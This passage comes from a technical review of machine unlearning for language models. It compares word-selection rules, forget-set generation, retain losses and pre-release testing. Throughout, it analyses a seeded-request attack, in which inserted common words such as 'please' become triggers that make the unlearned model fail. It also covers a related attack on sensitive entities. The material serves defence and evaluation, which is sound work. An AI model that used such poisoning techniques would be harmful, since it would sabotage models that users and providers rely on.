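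The model then trains towards a corrected copy of its original predictions. At each position to be forgotten, the copy removes the actual word and divides its probability among the other words in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose the original model gave "1988" a probability of 0.6, "1990" and "1985" 0.1 each, and all other words 0.2 in total. The corrected probabilities are 0 for "1988", 0.25 for each of the other two years, and 0.5 for everything else. At the remaining positions the original prediction is unchanged, so the ordinary words in the forget set serve as a retain set. Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a fixed end point.

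| Method | TOFU: probability of forgotten answers | TOFU: utility | RWKU: knowledge of forgotten people | RWKU: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.000 | 0.625 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.294 | 0.557 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| SHRED | 0.055 | 0.637 | 27.7 | 56.5 |

Before unlearning, the RWKU model scored 80.1 on the people to be forgotten and 63.5 on utility, so SHRED achieved a large amount of forgetting with a modest loss of utility. Removing the actual word at every position gave a worse balance between forgetting and utility than removing it at 50% to 75% of positions. A provider that uses LoRA would gain less from the method, since utility settled about eight points lower than with full fine-tuning.

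### Learning the weights from the retain set

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define a private word by what happens when the model forgets it. If the model can forget the word and still do as well as possible on the retain set, the word belongs to the private part. If forgetting it must harm performance on the retain set, it belongs to ordinary language. They call the unavoidable cost the retain conflict of word i:

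$$\kappa_i = \min_{\theta}\Big[\big(R(\theta) - R^{*}\big) + \big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big)\Big]$$

R(θ) is the loss on the retain set, and R* is its lowest possible value. The second bracket measures how far the forget loss on word i is from its lowest possible value.

Calculating this would take a separate training run for every word, so Yüce and colleagues learn the weights and the model together. A small scoring function turns the model's internal representation of each word into a weight. All weights start at one half, and training alternates between updating the model and updating the scoring function. Extra terms in the loss push each weight towards 0 or 1 and keep the average near a chosen budget. They prove that if private and ordinary words separate cleanly, the best solution within a small enough budget selects only private words, but concede that natural language may fit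 this assumption only roughly.

The evaluation used reworded questions and had another language model judge the answers, so a model could not score well merely by avoiding one phrasing. The net score is the percentage of forget-set performance removed minus the percentage of retain-set performance lost.

| Method | TOFU 10%, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | RWKU, Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 22.4 | 45.2 |
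| NPO | 43.0 | 8.5 |
| Learned weights | 91.7 | 58.7 |

These results come from single runs. The comparison with GD also mixes two changes, the learned weights and a different forget loss. That loss has the form $p^{\beta}\log p$, which is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, so it stops lowering a word's probability at about 0.37 when β is 1 and about 0.14 when β is 0.5.

A further experiment tested the two changes separately and together on a 1-billion-parameter model. Correct labels for every word gave a net score of 39.5 with gradient ascent. The loss with a stopping point gave 41.5 without any word selection. Correct labels and the stopping loss together gave 86.2, and the learned weights came close, at 78.1. A provider that picks the right words but keeps plain gradient ascent therefore gains little, as Zhou and colleagues also found with NPO.

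Yüce and colleagues also measured how well each rule ranks private words above ordinary ones on TOFU, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The learned weights did best but scored only 75, so even they make many mistakes on honest text. Entropy and a rule that selects only nouns scored about 67 to 68, and rules that compare two models scored between 54 and 63.

### One seeded sentence under each rule

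Suppose a requester inserts two words into the sentence about the invented book: "The author of Watermelon on the Moon, please note, was born in 1988." The provider's model was trained on the sentence without those words. We can work out how each rule would treat "please" from the rule's definition, though nobody has run the experiment.

| Rule | Would it spare "please"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants, one trained on the submitted text | No | Only that assistant expects "please" here |
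| Two assistants, one trained on the provider's stored copy | Yes | Neither assistant expects it |
| Labels from GPT-4 | Almost certainly | The word carries no private information |
| Blank-filling with DistilBERT | Probably | "Please" is an obvious guess before "note" |
| Nouns only | Yes | "Please" is not a noun |
| Entropy | Probably not | Many words could follow the comma |
| SHRED | No | The model gives the word a very low probability |
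| Learned weights | Depends | The retain set may or may not contain "please" |

Entropy and SHRED do badly here because they treat uncertainty or surprise as a sign that a word carries information. In an unaltered document, names and dates tend to be the hardest words to predict. A word inserted after training is also hard to predict, because it did not appear there in the training data.

The entropy rule weights each word by how uncertain the model is about what comes at that position, regardless of which word was inserted there. Suppose four words from the sentence have entropies of 2.0 for "please", 0.6 for "born", 0.2 for "in" and 1.2 for "1988". These add up to 4, so over these four words the weights equal the entropies, and the model is pushed harder to forget "please" than the date. The "then" that Ren and colleagues put at the start of sentences would probably get an even larger weight,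 because almost any word can begin a sentence.

To evade learned weights, an attacker needs a word that is rare in the retain set. Forgetting such a word does not hurt performance on the retain set, so the word counts as private under the definition of retain conflict. An attacker can easily evade the noun rule by seeding requests with common nouns such as "people" or "answer". In theory, GPT-4 labels are the most robust, but they require the provider to disclose the document or run its own capable labelling model.

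Shared passages are a problem for rules that always forget a fixed amount. SHRED ranks the words within each text and forgets the lowest half, so for a 200-word essay with a 1,000-word software licence attached, it would forget 600 words. At least 400 of them would come from the licence, even if the other 200 were the entire essay. Long documents make this worse because SHRED splits them into pieces, and it would forget half the words even in a piece that contained only licence text. Entropy weights add up to the length of the text, so that piece would also get as much total weight as any other piece of the same length. A comparison between two assistants would spare the licence if the retain set contained a copy, but a small retain sample might not.

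### The seeded word stays in the prefix

All the rules above decide which words the model should stop predicting. They don't change the text that comes before those words. Suppose a rule works perfectly and selects only "1988". The remaining term of the loss is

$$\log p(\text{1988} \mid \text{The author of Watermelon on the Moon, please note, was born in})$$

and "please" is still in the prefix, so it can become a cue just as it can under uniform forgetting.

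In the TOFU attack by Ren and colleagues, "please" appeared only in the prefix, so excluding it from the words to be forgotten would have had no effect. In the RWKU attack, "then" was both a target and part of the prefix, so word selection could have removed only part of the problem. The backdoor account by Dang and colleagues also suggests that word selection would not be enough, since a trigger acts as part of the input.

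Selection may still weaken the cue. In a ten-word answer, uniform forgetting ties all ten words to "please", while a perfect selection ties only one or two. The preservation loss and SHRED also train the model to predict the answer's ordinary words as usual while "please" is in the prompt, which should make refusals and gibberish less likely. This would not necessarily keep the informative words correct, so a question about the Eiffel Tower that contains "please" might get a fluent answer with the wrong city. Koh and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that changing the weights changes only the training loss, and a small shift in an early word can change the rest of an answer.

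Every experiment described above used an honest forget set. No group appears to have run any of these methods on a seeded request. A simple test would run each method once on the seeded TOFU questions and then measure trigger utility. Until someone does this, a provider has good evidence that selecting words reduces the ordinary harm of unlearning, but only a partial argument that it reduces the harm of an attack.

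A provider that can identify an inserted word can also delete it from the text before unlearning, which removes it from the prefix as well. It could instead have a language model reword each item to keep the facts without the requester's phrasing. Both methods are also untested against seeded requests, but they act on the part of the input that the attack uses.

### Starting from a name

A more thorough version of this idea takes only a name or a one-sentence description from the requester. The provider then generates the forget set from knowledge stored in the model. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes such a system, MAGE, and cites the seeded-request attack as one reason for it.

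MAGE first asks the model ten times to write five to ten short statements about the person. It extracts the people, works, places and dates from each response and gives every item v a score:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of responses that mention } v}{\text{number of responses}}$$

MAGE discards items that appear in fewer than 20% of the responses (30% on TOFU), since they are probably noise. It then asks the model how each remaining item relates to the person, which brings up further items. It repeats this up to two steps away from the name on RWKU and three on TOFU. The result is a network in which the link between two items is stronger if the model mentions them together more often.

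MAGE next takes random walks through the network, favouring strong links, and turns each linked pair into a question. For Taylor Swift, one question is "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" The forget loss covers only her name in the answer. Walks that avoid the target produce questions about neighbouring people, such as one with the answer "Ed Sheeran". These questions serve as retain text. The provider can then use any standard unlearning method.

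An attacker cannot insert "please" here. The provider's own wording could still become a trigger, because its questions will tend to start in the same few ways. The neighbouring questions should counteract this, since they have the same form and the model must keep answering them. When general Wikipedia text replaced them, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with GD. That drop is small, and nobody has tested whether generated questions create trigger words.

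A prompt published with *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) asks a model to list up to 100 items that characterise the target, avoiding generic terms such as "book", "author" and "person". A provider could use such a prompt to keep common words out of the list, although the sentences built around the items would still contain them.

#### How well it works

The table shows results for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on RWKU, averaged over eight celebrities. It compares MAGE with a forget set that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia passages. The first two scores are ROUGE-L recall, and TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

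| Method | Forget set | Facts about the target | Facts about neighbours | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| GD | From Wikipedia | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.371 |
| GD | MAGE | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |
| NPO | From Wikipedia | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 |
| NPO | MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

MAGE removed more about the target but also did more harm. With NPO, the quiz score fell by 59% while MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.424 to 0.412, so a provider checking only MMLU would have missed the damage. The paper describes utility as preserved, which is hard to reconcile with the quiz scores. Generating the text from the model is probably not the cause, because a second forget set, based on Wikipedia and with more thorough coverage, reduced the quiz score about as much under NPO (to 0.153). Making a model thoroughly forget a famous person seems to remove a lot of other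 knowledge too.

On TOFU, the model had to forget two invented authors. It still reproduced 16% of the reference answers after GD with the benchmark's own question-answer pairs, and 44% after GD with the pairs from MAGE. Results for invented authors are probably the better guide to requests from private individuals, about whom a model has also learned only a few scattered facts.

Building the network requires no training but takes many queries. MAGE needed about 88 rounds of questions per celebrity and 14 per invented author. With up to ten queries a round, that is at most about 880 and 140 queries, which takes much less computation than fine-tuning. The networks built from three models' answers about Taylor Swift had little in common, so a provider would have to repeat the process for every model it offers.

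#### What it misses and what it gets wrong

A forget set generated from a name covers only what the model happens to output. For one invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, MAGE recovered his birthplace, his literary prize and several of his books, but missed his parents' jobs. It also gave two birth years, one of them wrong, and listed books he had not written. A simpler method, which asks the model to write and answer questions about the author, found the parents' jobs but missed the prize and the books. Facts that neither method finds stay in the model, and someone who asks the right question may still get them.

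False items in a forget set seem to matter less than one would expect. In one test, gradient ascent worked about equally well on forget sets ranging from entirely correct to entirely false. The paper treats this as reassuring, but if false statements about a person work as well as true ones, the update is probably acting more on the person's name and the general style of the questions than on particular facts. The result is also in tension with the finding by Kim and colleagues that forgetting facts the model never learned does extra damage to its knowledge of other authors.

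An update that acts on the name would be a problem for people who share one. If a private individual called Michael Jordan sent in only his name, the model would describe the basketball player, and the provider would make it forget the wrong man. Adding a short description reduces the risk, but a model with little information about the requester may still fill the gaps with facts about the better-known person. None of the experiments covers this case. A provider could catch the obvious mistakes by having someone compare the generated statements with the request before unlearning starts.

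Someone can also abuse the system by naming a competitor, a critic or a politician, so the provider still has to verify who is asking and on whose behalf. A product whose name is an everyday word would be an especially bad target, since unlearning it would turn that word into a cue to forget even if the request contained no seeded text.

Even a genuine request may cover only part of what the model learned about a person, such as the contents of one old article. By the standard of retraining, the model should keep whatever it learned about the person from other documents, but a forget set built from the name alone does not distinguish between the sources.

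A copyright request would name a work instead of a person, and the provider would have to find the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) reports that searching a training corpus for matching words or exact passages finds pieces of a work, but the resulting forget sets are not selective. These searches also miss paraphrases and translations. The same forget set affected a model's abilities differently under three unlearning algorithms, so a set that is safe with one algorithm may not be safe with another.

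*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that would still work after a switch to names. The attacker submits requests that damage what the model knows about a sensitive entity that none of them mentions. The attacker needs no access to the training data or to the model's internals before the model is released. A provider that reviewed every name on its list would find nothing wrong, because the target is not on it.

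## Whether retain data limits the damage

Narrowing the forget set changes only one of the two terms in the unlearning objective. The other term, the retain loss, is meant to preserve everything else, but it did not protect common words in Ren and colleagues' attack experiments. All three methods they attacked already trained on a retain set.

### How the two usual retain losses work

The first kind is ordinary training on retained text. For a retained question x with answer y, the loss is

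$$L_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, \theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which falls as the model gives each word of the answer a higher probability. GD, NPO and IDK all used this loss in the attack experiments.

The second kind is a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The provider keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word v. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

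$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $p_\theta$ is the current model's. Suppose the original model gave "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two models agree.

Ordinary training can make the model better at the retained text than it was before unlearning. The KL penalty preserves the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge, but it works on any text, even text without correct answers. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start of unlearning, because the model and the frozen copy are identical, so it counteracts changes only after the model has drifted.

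Both losses are sums over positions in the retain set, and each term concerns the model's prediction after one particular prefix. The protection spreads to other text because all predictions share the same parameters, but the loss doesn't guarantee how far. If "please" never appears in the retain set, two unlearned models could behave identically on every retained question while one answers polite questions normally and the other refuses them all. Both would have the same retain loss, and the forget loss may be lower for the second. A larger weight λ would not help, because it multiplies a sum that has no term about "please". Ren and colleagues also note that the retain data may not contain the common words found in the forget data.

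### When the attacker aims at the retain set

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of retain loss against altered pictures. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy on the remaining training pictures, in percentage points, among five random forget sets of each size. The attacker had full access to the model.

| Pictures in the request | CIFAR-10, no retain loss | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, KL penalty | ImageNet, no retain loss | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, KL penalty |
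|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 50 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

With either retain loss, the model lost between 89 and 97 points in the attack. Requests of 20 pictures that the attacker had prepared against one of the three unlearning methods still caused a loss of 91 to 94 points when a different method was used.

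These figures understate how much retain losses can help, because the retain loss had almost no time to take effect. The provider's run made one pass over the forget set in batches of 128 pictures, so a request of 100 pictures or fewer led to a single update. The KL penalty contributes practically nothing to that update because its gradient is still zero. Ordinary training on the remaining pictures also contributes little, since the classifier already got nearly all of them right. Language-model unlearning takes many more steps, which gives a retain loss time to correct the drift.

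The attacker in these experiments also targeted the retained pictures. A seeded request, by contrast, mostly preserves how well the model handles the retained text and harms its responses to prompts that the retain set doesn't cover.

### Choosing the retained text

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) says that providers work with only a sample of the remaining data for reasons of storage, privacy and access. Its own sample combines text close in subject to the forget set with general text from Wikipedia. *CURaTE* (2026) argues that gathering retain data delays every unlearning request, and counts 6,594 retain examples across four benchmarks, 3,800 of them for TOFU.

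The most useful retain data may also be the hardest to find. According to *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), unlearning most directly affects data that resembles the request, and a provider has little such data when the request concerns private information.

The amount of retain data seems to matter less than its content. *RA²* (2026) reduced a retain set of 500 Wikipedia examples in steps to 25, repeating the remaining examples so that the model saw the same number in total. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25, with no steady decline in between. On one test of material adjacent to the forget set, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 51.8%, while on another it fell from 56.3% to 48.4%. By contrast, *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) restricted the retain data to questions from a single subject,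 and most of the methods it compared lost about 0.15 in accuracy on the retained questions. The two experiments used different methods, so they don't prove that variety matters more than volume, but a provider with limited time should probably prioritize variety.

#### Text that resembles the forget set

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) divides retained data into adjacent examples, which are correlated with the forget set and so more sensitive to forgetting, and remote ones. A text can be adjacent in several ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes entities directly connected to the target, entities that share something with it (such as other Italian historians of the same period), and questions with the same grammatical form. It cites earlier work in which questions of the same form were damaged most. This matters for seeded requests because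 adding "Could you please tell me" changes a question's form but not its subject.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on this. Peleg, Singh and colleagues made models forget real topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and wrote several kinds of questions that the models should still be able to answer. Some have the same form as the forgotten questions but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others use a word from the forget set in an unrelated sense, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific.

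They first unlearned the Challenger disaster with an earlier dataset that lacked such questions. The table shows the percentage of retained questions that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model then answered correctly.

| Model | General knowledge | Same form as forgotten questions | Same words as forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86 | 36 | 70 |
| GD | 64 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 |
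| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 |

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse and adjusts the balance between the forget and retain losses during training. NPO and RMU looked nearly undamaged on general knowledge but lost 12 and 14 points, respectively, on questions that only shared a word with the forget set. In one example, Peleg and colleagues asked for the first letter that appears twice in "Challenger". The original model and JensUn++ correctly answered L, while all the other unlearned models gave wrong answers or gibberish. They attribute these failures to "Challenger" appearing only in the forget set.

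They then repeated the unlearning with a dataset that included retained questions of all these kinds, and tested the models on different questions. The average score over all retained questions was 51.1% before unlearning. With GD, it was 23.8% after training on the old data and 45.2% after training on the new. NPO did no better on retained questions with the new data (40.8% with the old and 39.8% with the new), but forgetting was far more thorough, as the share of target facts that at least one question could still draw out fell from 96% to 12%.

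The new dataset also changed the forgotten questions and added retained facts about related subjects, so the gains do not measure the effect of shared words alone. Still, the Challenger case is close to a seeded request, because in both a word appears in the forget set but not in the retain set, and the unlearned model then fails on unrelated questions that contain the word.

#### Matching the retain set to the request

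A provider could use this result against seeding by making every common word in the forget set appear about as often in the retain set. In the attack on 10% of TOFU, the provider would reword about 128 retain questions to include "please", in addition to the four or so that might already contain it. The word would then no longer predict whether the model should act ignorant. The provider would not have to decide whether the requester acted in bad faith, and the same procedure would work if the attacker had spread the additions over dozens of words.

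Nobody appears to have tested this. TOFU's retain set covers only invented authors, so the model might learn to answer polite questions about authors and still fail on polite questions about geography. The reworded questions should therefore also cover general subjects.

Some methods for choosing retain data automatically could make the damage worse. The baselines in *GRACE* (2026) choose the text least similar to the forget set. If a request is seeded with common text, they would tend to leave out the wording that needs protection. GRACE's own method groups candidate examples by the updates they would cause and takes ten from each group, which should give a varied set.

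Word matching would also miss another kind of neighbour. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* finds that a model may store two entities in overlapping internal representations even when they seem to have nothing in common. To detect such pairs, the paper's method inserts each name into the same set of sentences, reads the model's internal vector for the name at every layer, and removes the variation that all the vectors share. It flags a pair if the similarity of their vectors reaches 0.9 (out of 1) at any layer. The paper uses the flagged pairs to guide a repair after unlearning, but a provider could also use them to choose subjects for the retain set.

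### Training on mixed prompts

Ren and colleagues propose a defence that does not require the provider to identify the trigger words. Their scope-aware unlearning adds a third term to the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_u(\theta) + \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\; x_f\in D_f}\big[L_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_f \oplus x,\, \theta)\big]$$

$L_u$ is the original objective, including both its forget and retain losses. $D_r$ is the retain set, $D_f$ is the forget set, ⊕ joins two prompts, and η is the weight of the new term.

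In each training batch, the provider puts a prompt $x_f$ from the forget set in front of a prompt x from the retain set, then trains the model in the ordinary way to give y, the answer to the retained prompt only. With the earlier example, the joined prompt might be "Could you please tell me when the author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and the training answer would give only the tower's location. The provider builds these prompts from text it already has, so the method needs no new data.

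The new term trains the model on prompts that put unlearning signals next to questions it should answer. Without such training, one cue can spoil a whole prompt. The term also makes "please" a weaker predictor of ignorance. If each of the 132 forget questions with "please" appears once in a joined prompt, 132 examples pair the word with ignorance and about 136 pair it with a normal answer, up from about four without the joined prompts. A weight η above 1 shifts the balance further towards normal answers.

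The same calculation applies to the private names, which also appear in the joined prompts with normal answers. The model therefore has to learn which question the answer is for, and a heavy weight could weaken the forgetting.

#### Results on questions and answers

The next table shows the effect of the term on seeded requests from TOFU. Each cell gives the score without the term, then the score with it. The third column gives the share of the harm from the added words that the term undid, where full recovery means reaching the trigger utility measured after an honest request.

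| Setting | Trigger utility | Harm undone | Clean utility | Recall of forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD, 5% | 0.236 → 0.558 | 76% | 0.708 → 0.655 | 0.002 → 0.020 |
| Llama, GD, 10% | 0.160 → 0.684 | 100% | 0.752 → 0.750 | 0.008 → 0.199 |
| Llama, NPO, 5% | 0.552 → 0.672 | 63% | 0.777 → 0.699 | 0.247 → 0.203 |
| Llama, NPO, 10% | 0.217 → 0.734 | 100% | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.225 → 0.256 |
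| Llama, IDK, 5% | 0.354 → 0.608 | 86% | 0.654 → 0.660 | 0.025 → 0.026 |
| Llama, IDK, 10% | 0.164 → 0.596 | 130% | 0.574 → 0.689 | 0.029 → 0.029 |
| Mistral, GD, 5% | 0.183 → 0.307 | 44% | 0.443 → 0.411 | 0.021 → 0.016 |
| Mistral, GD, 10% | 0.056 → 0.216 | 46% | 0.378 → 0.410 | 0.002 → 0.005 |
| Mistral, NPO, 5% | 0.243 → 0.395 | 49% | 0.566 → 0.412 | 0.153 → 0.255 |
| Mistral, NPO, 10% | 0.012 → 0.198 | 34% | 0.584 → 0.438 | 0.068 → 0.007 |
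| Mistral, IDK, 5% | 0.193 → 0.375 | 66% | 0.540 → 0.468 | 0.024 → 0.024 |
| Mistral, IDK, 10% | 0.192 → 0.373 | 74% | 0.515 → 0.455 | 0.027 → 0.029 |

The retain term raised trigger utility in all twelve settings. On Llama with a 10% request, it undid all of the harm from the added words, whichever method the provider used. Trigger utility also varied less between runs in eleven of the twelve settings.

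Llama with GD at 10% forgot less in exchange, reproducing about 20% of the wording of the answers it was supposed to forget, compared with under 1% without the term. NPO left the same amount (0.199) after an honest request on the same model, so the result is not unusually bad, but GD's main advantage over NPO is that it forgets more completely. The standard deviation was 0.109, so some runs probably left considerably more of the private material than others.

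Mistral recovered much less and also lost clean utility in five of its six settings. The worst case is NPO at 10%, where the term raised trigger utility by 0.186 and lowered clean utility by 0.146. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many prompts contain the trigger word. The two effects balance when the share s of such prompts satisfies

$$0.186\,s = 0.146\,(1-s)$$

which gives s ≈ 0.44. If fewer than 44% of prompts contained "please", the average user would be better off without the defence. For Llama with GD at 10%, the same calculation gives a share of less than 1%. A provider might still accept a lower average in order to avoid a model that fails completely on some prompts, although a score of 0.198 is still very poor.

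All of these results come from seeded requests. A provider would have to apply the term to every request, because it would not know which ones were seeded, and how much this would harm honest requesters is unknown.

#### Results on prose and with LoRA

On RWKU, where the forget set is prose about a celebrity, the term did better on Mistral than on Llama.

| Model and method | Trigger utility, honest | Trigger utility, seeded | Trigger utility, seeded with the term | Clean utility, seeded with the term |
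|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.607 | 0.415 | 0.586 | 0.606 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.450 | 0.382 | 0.510 | 0.547 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.589 | 0.289 | 0.797 | 0.835 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.536 | 0.392 | 0.506 | 0.618 |

With GD on Mistral, both scores came close to the original model's 0.812 and 0.842, while recall of the forgotten person stayed at 0.022. The retain term removed nearly all the ordinary damage of unlearning as well as the damage from the attack. With NPO on Mistral, the model forgot less, and recall rose from 0.064 to 0.151.

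Ren and colleagues suggest that the term helps with clean prompts on RWKU because the forgotten and retained texts have less in common there than on TOFU, so extra training on correct answers does not conflict with the forgetting. If so, part of the gain may be unrelated to mixed prompts. The term adds a lot of training on retained text, and raising the weight λ of the ordinary retain loss might have had some of the same effect on clean prompts. Their additional experiments covered LoRA and the number of training steps but did not include this comparison.

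With LoRA on 10% of TOFU, the term raised trigger utility after a seeded request from 0.093 to 0.458 for GD, from 0.345 to 0.763 for NPO and from 0.379 to 0.685 for IDK. The NPO and IDK scores are slightly above those after an honest request. However, the NPO model still reproduced 47% of the wording of the answers it was supposed to forget, up from 40% without the term.

#### Setting the weight, and what the term leaves out

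The weight η varied across settings. On TOFU it was 5 in most cases, but for Llama with GD it was 2 for the 5% request and 12 for the larger one (which the published settings label as 15%, although the experiments used 10%). On RWKU it was 10 for GD and 40 for NPO. Ren and colleagues give no rule for choosing these values. A provider facing an unfamiliar request would have to find a good value itself, and a poor choice could leave either the trigger or the private data in place. The provider could tune η on held-out joined prompts without knowing the trigger word.

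The term also slows training. A step of GD processes two questions and two answers, and each joined prompt contains two questions and one answer. The term therefore adds between 50% and 100% more text, depending on how long the answers are.

Scope-aware unlearning protects the normal part of a prompt that contains an unlearning signal, but not knowledge in the forget set itself. If a request contains a standard software licence, the joined prompts teach the model to answer other questions after reading the licence, but the forget loss still makes the licence's words less likely. A user who asks for the text of the licence could get a wrong version. To prevent that, the provider would have to remove the licence from the forget set or put a copy in the retain set.

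### Adding noise to the retained text

The random-noise method by Dang and colleagues changes the target of the retain loss. During unlearning, the provider runs the retained text through the frozen original model and adds a small random vector to its internal representation at one layer. It then trains the unlearned model to match either the disturbed representation (for RMU and similar methods) or the predictions that follow from it (for NPO and similar methods). This is meant to make the model react less when a word from the forget set causes a small disturbance. The method needs no extra runs of the model.

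They support it with a theorem about how often the added noise cancels the effect of an inserted word, meaning that the word no longer raises the model's error. The probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}\;\frac{1}{1+G}\right]$$

where a is the variance of the disturbance from the inserted word, b is the variance of the added noise, and G is how sensitive the model's error is with the word present, relative to its sensitivity without it. If a and b are equal and G is 1, the probability is 0.35. Making b four times larger raises it to 0.42, and it can never exceed one half. The paper describes the cancellation as happening with high probability, which this formula does not support, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

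Dang and colleagues repeated their "SARS-CoV-2" test, adding noise while the model unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct answers without the noise, and the second is the percentage with it. Lower is better in the last column.

| Method | MMLU with the inserted term | Ordinary MMLU | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 → 52.3 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
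| NPO with MSE | 43.2 → 46.3 | 56.2 → 56.7 | 26.2 → 28.8 |
| NPO with KL | 29.4 → 48.0 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| Preference for "I don't know", with MSE | 24.9 → 56.0 | 53.5 → 53.0 | 25.9 → 29.2 |

Before unlearning, the scores were 59.8, 58.4 and 54.4. The noise helped all nine methods tested. On average, it restored 66% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants and 52% for the preference-based methods. For individual methods, the share restored ranged from 18.5% for NPO with MSE to 91% for the "I don't know" method.

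Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, gave less consistent results. Dropout restored NPO with MSE to 58.7% on the altered questions, but only because the model had hardly forgotten anything and still answered 51.9% of the hazardous questions. For one preference-based method, weight decay worked better than the noise.

The amount of noise needs careful tuning, because accuracy on the altered questions rises at first and then falls when the noise becomes too strong. On eight other general tests, most scores changed by less than one point, though the score on a truthfulness test fell by 2.6 points in the worst case. Models trained with noise also seemed to regain the forgotten knowledge faster when trained on a few examples from the forget set. This matters most to a provider that publishes its model's parameters, since anyone could then do such training.

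Dang and colleagues did not test seeded requests, and the term they inserted, unlike "please", belonged to the forgotten subject. Their theory also assumes that an inserted word moves the representation by a small random amount, centred near zero. A word that an attacker has repeated in a third of the forget questions might instead move it consistently towards a refusal, and noise that averages zero would be less suited to countering that. To test this, researchers would only need to add the noise while a model unlearns the seeded TOFU questions, then ask it polite questions about other subjects.

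## Testing the model before release and repairing it

The provider has to examine the finished model, because a seeded request can get past all the earlier protections. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites research suggesting that checking only the forget set may not rule out a stealthy attack. Honest requests can also damage the model, as Kim and colleagues found when the forget set did not match the model's knowledge, so the provider should run the same tests after every request.

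### Asking the same question twice

The main test uses pairs of questions unrelated to the erasure request. The provider first lists suspect words and phrases, which are those that appear more often in the request than in similar ordinary text. It then asks the model each question with and without one of them, for example "Could you please tell me where the Eiffel Tower is?" and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" Both versions have the same answer, so any difference in scores comes from the wording.

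An added word can make a question slightly harder for any model. The provider should therefore also test the same pairs on the model from before unlearning and on a copy that has unlearned an unseeded version of the request. It can take the unseeded version from its own stored copy of the document or generate one from the requester's name. Ren and colleagues' published scores for Llama, with NPO and 10% of TOFU, show what each of the three models adds to the comparison.

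| Model | Clean utility | Trigger utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.014 |
| After an unseeded request | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.002 |
| After a seeded request | 0.765 | 0.217 | 0.548 |

The two unlearned models have lost similar amounts of clean utility, so only the gap of 0.548 points to the added words.

In all the published averages, which cover twelve TOFU settings and four RWKU settings, the gap was at most 0.062 after an honest request and at least 0.139 after a seeded one. A provider that held back every model with a gap above 0.1 would have stopped all the seeded models and released all the honest ones. However, that threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and it relies on averaging over five runs and testing the exact word the attacker used. A single run could fall on the wrong side of the threshold, although the attack did little harm in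 seeded runs with a small gap.

The number of questions matters as well. Suppose the provider marks answers right or wrong, and the two answers in a pair disagree on 20% of the questions. With n pairs, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}}$$

which is 0.045 for 100 pairs and 0.022 for 400. With 400 pairs, a gap of 0.1 is more than four standard errors from zero.

If an attacker spreads the additions over many words, the provider may have no obvious words to test. It could then test each of the 1,000 most common words in its users' prompts with 100 pairs, which takes about 100,000 extra answers. Around a dozen harmless words would exceed the threshold by chance, so it would retest every word that exceeds it with fresh questions. It should also add several common words to a question at once, since their effects may only show in combination. For a shared passage such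 as a software licence, it can ask the model to continue the passage, then ask an unrelated question after it.

### What the average hides

How much the damage lowers the average depends on how many prompts contain the trigger word. If 20% of them do, average utility for the seeded model is

$$0.8 \times 0.765 + 0.2 \times 0.217 \approx 0.655$$

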